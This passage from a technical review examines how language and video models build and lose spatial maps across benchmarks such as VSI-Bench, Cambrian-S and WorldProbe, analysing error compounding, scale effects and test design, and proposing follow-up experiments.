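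The probe must be accurate to begin with. The position probe of Okcu and colleagues finds the exact cell in only a third of cases even right after a sighting, so a moderate decline would be hard to detect with it.

A final step would test whether the model uses the decoded position. The researcher creates two logs that differ only in whether the chair is at (2, 0) or (5, 0), then copies the activations for the sighting from the second log into the first. Copying one layer may not be enough, so the test should also cover groups of layers. If the chair moves to (5, 0) on the written map and the model's answers and steps change to match, all three depend on the same stored information. If only the answers and steps change, the written map has another source, and its errors would be weak evidence about the information the agent acts on.

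## Behavioural evidence on global maps and longer tasks

A model can read every view correctly and still produce a wrong map. Suppose an agent stands in a doorway at (0, 4), facing east into a new room. It sees a lamp three units ahead, at (3, 4), and a table one unit to the right of the lamp, at (3, 3). If the model has lost track of a turn and believes that the agent is facing north, it records the lamp at (0, 7) and the table at (1, 7).

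The local map is perfect, and the lamp and the table are one unit apart on the global map, as they are in the building. But the whole room is rotated 90 degrees around the doorway on the global map, so the distances between objects in different rooms are wrong. A chair at (2, 0) in the first room is 4.1 units from the lamp in the building but 7.3 units from it on the map.

In a building whose rooms form a loop, the agent could re-enter the first room through a different door and find the chair in a place that contradicts the map. Robotics engineers call this loop closure and use it to correct a whole map at once. Zhang and colleagues generate only buildings without loops, so no second route can reveal the mistake. Looking back from the doorway still could, but an agent that has finished with a room has little reason to do so. If it did turn to face south, it would see the chair four units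 ahead and two to the left. The model would calculate the chair's position as if the agent were facing east and get (4, 6), which conflicts with the recorded (2, 0).

Rotated rooms are unlikely to be the main cause of the poor maps in *Theory of Space*, because both models got the agent's heading right more than 93% of the time, even with images. They did much worse on the agent's position, and a wrong position shifts a room without rotating it. If the model places the agent at (1, 4), it will put the lamp at (4, 4) and the table at (4, 3). A scoring program could detect both shifted and rotated rooms by sliding and turning each room separately to fit the true layout. If most of the error disappears, the model has mapped the rooms correctly but not how they connect.

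### Maps written after watching a video

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors. In a separate test, they showed models a video and asked them to place certain kinds of objects on a 10 × 10 grid covering the whole scene. They counted the distance between each pair of objects as correct if it was within one grid unit of the true distance. Rotating the whole map doesn't affect this measure, but rotating one room relative to the others does.

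The table shows the percentage of correct distances for two models from 2024. The last column is a new calculation of what a model would score by placing both objects at random in the square, using the middle of each distance range.

| True distance (grid units) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.1 | 64 | 59 | 15 |
| 2.1–3.3 | 48 | 45 | 23 |
| 3.3–4.4 | 35 | 42 | 27 |
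| 4.4–5.5 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| 5.5–6.6 | 28 | 15 | 26 |
| 6.6–7.8 | 12 | 23 | 22 |
| 7.8–8.9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 8.9–10.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both models do far better than chance on objects close together, but not on objects more than about five and a half units apart. Yang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a model forms "a series of local world models" instead of a unified map.

A unified map at the wrong scale could produce a similar decline, because the tolerance is one grid unit at every distance. If a model gets the whole layout right but draws it 20% too small, a distance of 2 becomes 1.6, which counts as correct, while a distance of 9 becomes 7.2, which counts as wrong. Only pairs up to five units apart would pass. Scale errors are likely in this test because the model has to judge where the scene ends before it can fit the scene to the grid.

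Gemini's scores for the longest distances also suggest that its maps may be too compact. Local maps joined at random should do about as well as random placement, but Gemini does worse in the last three rows, as it would if it crowded the objects into part of the grid. The comparison is rough because the researchers use the closest pair when there are several objects of one kind, which makes long distances rarer under random placement too. Rescaling each map to its best fit before scoring would show how much of the decline comes from scale.

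Each model wrote its map only once, after the video, so the decline with distance is not evidence of a decline over time. Objects that are far apart in a room may also appear at widely separated times in the video. To separate the effects of distance and time, a researcher could compare pairs of objects that are equally far apart in the room but have different time gaps between their appearances.

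Yang, Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini to explain its wrong answers. In one video, the camera panned right from the bed to a window. Gemini answered that a person who had walked from the door to the bed must turn right to face the window, but the correct answer was left. It had described the camera's movement correctly but applied it in the wrong frame of reference. The researchers attributed about 71% of 163 errors to this or similar mistakes in spatial reasoning. The true causes may be different, because the researchers relied on explanations that Gemini wrote after answering.

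### Whether writing a map helped with distances

Some VSI-Bench questions ask which of four objects is closest to a fifth. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 46% of these correctly without a map and 56% after writing one. LLaVA-Video-72B improved from 36% to 42%, but the smaller LLaVA-Video-7B dropped from 40% to 32%.

All these scores are even numbers, which suggests that the researchers used the small version of the benchmark, with 50 questions of each type. If so, Gemini gained five correct answers and LLaVA-Video-7B lost four. These differences are too small to establish that writing a map helps in general, especially since on MindCube it raised scores by about two points at most over reasoning in words alone.

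The true map raised Gemini's score to 66% on the 10 × 10 grid and 78% on a 20 × 20 grid. The coarser grid probably loses information needed to answer the questions. In a room five metres wide, each cell of the 10 × 10 grid is half a metre across, but the four distances in a question may differ by as little as 15 centimetres. The questions are also about distances between the objects' nearest points, while the map gives only their centres. A model could therefore read the true map perfectly and still answer incorrectly.

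### When errors compound

Even a reliable model can fail often in a long episode if each step builds on the last. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never repairs them, the probability that it is still right after n steps is

P(n) = pⁿ

At 97% accuracy per step, 63% of episodes are still free of errors after 15 steps, and half are after about 23. The halfway point comes at 69 steps with 99% accuracy and at 693 with 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step can make the achievable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress.

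Sinha and colleagues separated execution from reasoning by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task. They attribute failures on longer versions of simple tasks to mistakes in carrying out the steps. Models also made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier errors, and making the models larger did not remove this effect. If the same happens here, the error rate rises during the episode and the 63% is too optimistic. Letting models think before answering reduced the effect, so it may be weaker in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are reasoning models.

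If a model's earlier maps stay in its context, errors in them could have the same effect. To test this, a researcher could change several entries in the earlier maps in some copies of the conversation, and score the model on the objects whose entries were left alone. If accuracy on those objects is also lower in the altered copies, the model is doing more than copying the wrong entries.

The formula underestimates accuracy if the model can correct itself. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, but also a 20% chance of repairing an existing one, for example because the agent sees the object again. After 15 steps it will be right about 87% of the time, and its accuracy will stay near that level in longer episodes. The errors may also not be independent. If the model makes errors at every step in 3% of buildings and never in the rest, 97% of episodes will be free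 of errors after 15 steps.

The formula is least suitable when the original observations are still in the context. A model that writes a map at step 15 can then work directly from what the agent saw, so a mistake in the step 5 map doesn't have to carry over. Errors can still build up within the calculation, because the model has to place each object by adding up all the agent's moves and turns before the sighting. The agent saw the chair from its starting point, so the model has nothing to add up, whether it writes the map at step 2 or step 15. For an object first seen at step 12, it has to add up the moves and turns from the first 11 steps.

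If errors compound within the calculation, the model will do worst on objects the agent first saw late in the episode, but if the model forgets, it will do worst on objects the agent has not seen for a long time, which are mostly the early ones. Plotting each object's error against both the number of steps before its first sighting and the number since its last would help distinguish compounding from forgetting.

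### Video generators, which have only their own output

A video world model generates a scene frame by frame while a user or program moves the camera. The formula describes this case more closely, because after the starting image the model depends mostly on frames it generated itself, so an error in one frame becomes part of the input for the next.

*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such systems with an automated agent that steered the camera for up to 180 seconds. Another model rated individual frames from 0 to 10 for how rich the scene was and whether the objects and their arrangement made sense. The ratings fell for all ten systems, by 0.9 to 5.6 points per minute. Because each rating covers a single frame, the ratings show that image quality declined but not whether the systems forgot a layout.

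The researchers tested memory by comparing frames taken from nearby viewpoints at least eight seconds apart. When the camera left a place and simply came back, some systems preserved the rough geometry but lost the textures. When it returned from a new direction, they often generated an entirely different scene. Tests in buildings without loops don't check for this kind of failure.

These results do not show that a language model would lose a layout in the same way. A video generator has only its own output to check against, whereas a language model exploring a simulated building receives true observations at every step and may be able to reread earlier ones.

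### More rooms and more objects

In Zhang and colleagues' tests with two to four rooms, each extra room also adds four objects and more observations and steps. The table gives the models' scores on the coordinate question when they read a program's log.

| Coordinate score (%) | 2 rooms, 8 objects | 3 rooms, 12 objects | 4 rooms, 16 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 97.2 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
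| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 90.1 | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 68.2 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 64.6 | 67.2 | 64.4 |

In text, GPT-5.2 loses only 2.4 points when the number of objects doubles, so its errors show little sign of compounding. Gemini loses 13.3 points in text but almost nothing in images. If Gemini generally lost track of positions as an episode grew longer, both scores should fall. The text log comes from the more thorough program, so Gemini may instead have trouble combining the log's many distance ranges.

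The four-room building also isn't much deeper than the smaller ones. One main room connects directly to the other three, so the agent never goes through more than two doors between any two rooms. A row of rooms would be a better test of compounding, because each additional room would depend on one more change of position and heading. Ideally, the researchers would keep the total number of objects the same.

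### Longer videos

In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) created VSI-SUPER, a pair of tests that use much longer videos. For the recall test, they edited an unusual object, such as a teddy bear, into four places in a video of a room, then joined this video to others to make one lasting between 10 minutes and four hours. The model has to name the places in the order the object appeared in them. For the counting test, they joined tours of different rooms, and the model has to count all objects of a certain kind.

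They also trained their own model, Cambrian-S, on about 590,000 spatial questions and answers. The version with seven billion parameters scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench, well above the 51.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. Its scores on the recall test depended heavily on how many frames it received:

| Frames the model receives | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 240 min |
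|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per second | 38.3% | 35.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 128 in total | 26.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 28.2% |

At one frame per second, the four-hour video contains 14,400 frames, and the model fails completely. With 128 frames per video, the score does not fall as the video gets longer. The decline in the first row therefore seems to come from the amount of input rather than the video's length.

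The second row is not evidence of good memory, though. In a four-hour video, 128 frames is one frame every 112 seconds, so the model probably never receives most of the inserted objects. If the questions offer four options, its scores are about what guessing would produce. The zeros in the first row are below that level, which suggests the model gave no usable answers to questions about the longest videos.

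To test for loss over time, a researcher could keep the video at 30 minutes and change only where the four edited scenes appear. If the model does worse when they come at the beginning than at the end, the delay, or at least the scenes' position in the input, affects its performance.

The counting results are even harder to interpret as a loss of knowledge. Cambrian-S scored 0.6% on the 10-minute videos with one frame per second, so its score could hardly fall further. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 10.9% on hour-long videos, and its counts stayed small and similar however many objects there were. The score depends on the relative error, so giving the same answer every time is enough to make it fall as the number of objects grows. A model that always answers "10" scores 70% when there are 12 objects and 0% when there are 20 or more.

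### What a better score on long videos means

Yang, Huang and colleagues improved the results by having Cambrian-S predict a representation of the next frame. They measured "surprise" as the difference between the prediction and the actual frame. For the recall test, the system compresses frames with little surprise and keeps its memory at a fixed size. For the counting test, it treats a very surprising frame as the start of a new room, counts the objects in each room and adds up the results. When the researchers repeated the counting question at ten points during each video, this method scored 38% on 10-minute videos and about 28% on two-hour ones. Two commercial assistants for live video scored under 15% on the shorter videos and close to zero on the longer ones.

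A reply, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025), disputes that these tests require spatial understanding. Its baseline processes each frame separately with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The baseline has no language model or long-term memory, yet it solves the recall test almost perfectly. A model can therefore pass the test by finding a few odd frames, so failing it does not show that a model has lost track of a building's layout.

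For the counting test, the reply repeats each 10-minute video up to five times. The correct count stays the same because no new objects appear. But a method that counts the objects in each segment and adds up the results will count the same chairs again every time the room reappears. The reply concludes that the method relies largely on the original videos never returning to a room.

### Exploring when a program keeps the map

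Agents can also explore badly when they don't have to remember the layout. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine language models on grids of 19 × 21 characters. Each move reveals the cells within two steps of the agent. A program keeps all revealed cells on the map and gives the model the agent's exact position. The model only has to choose the next move, and it has 400 moves to reach a goal or reveal the whole grid.

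The models trained for reasoning reliably reached the goal in all three layouts, but their routes were longer than the shortest possible ones, which took 24 to 26 moves. Other models were inconsistent. Models tended to prefer going up or right, which could send them in circles. Forgetting the layout cannot explain these loops, as it might in an ordinary exploration test, because the map showed the model which cells it had already revealed.

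Sandfuchs and colleagues gave each model only the current map and the one before it, because longer histories had caused looping and distraction. A longer history can therefore worsen a model's choices even if it adds no errors and the current map is correct. This is another reason to check whether the models in *Theory of Space* still had their old maps in context. If they did, removing those maps might improve the later ones, even with the building and the delay unchanged.

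### Larger worlds that change

*ForagerSim* (Musil, Kotík and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for worlds that can be many kilometres across, with mazes, smoke, moving people and rubble that the agent can push aside. The paper compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional robotics system that builds an explicit map, and with a human player, but it does not test language models.

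The trained agents did surprisingly well in simple layouts but fell short of the human in larger or more complicated ones, where the robotics system did well. Musil and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents' main weakness is reasoning with a map. That is plausible, but the comparison is between easier and harder worlds, so it does not show that an agent once knew a layout and then lost that knowledge. The robotics system had difficulty in worlds that changed, because its engineers have to add a rule for each new kind of change.

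The researchers also found that even the largest maze in an older memory benchmark was easy for agents without memory when they could collect the objects in any order. They therefore added a task modelled on an experiment with rats. The agent starts at a "home" well, goes to a randomly chosen well for a reward, and then has to return home for the next reward. A signal shows it the direction to the random well but not the way back, so it benefits from remembering where home is.

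This task could be adapted to measure how a language model loses spatial information over time. A researcher would keep the maze and both wells the same but hold the agent at the random well for 5, 20 or 80 steps before letting it return. If its route home gets longer with the delay, it is losing something it needs to find the way. Repeating the test with a map in the prompt, kept by a program, would show how much of the increase comes from losing the layout and how much from having a longer history to read.
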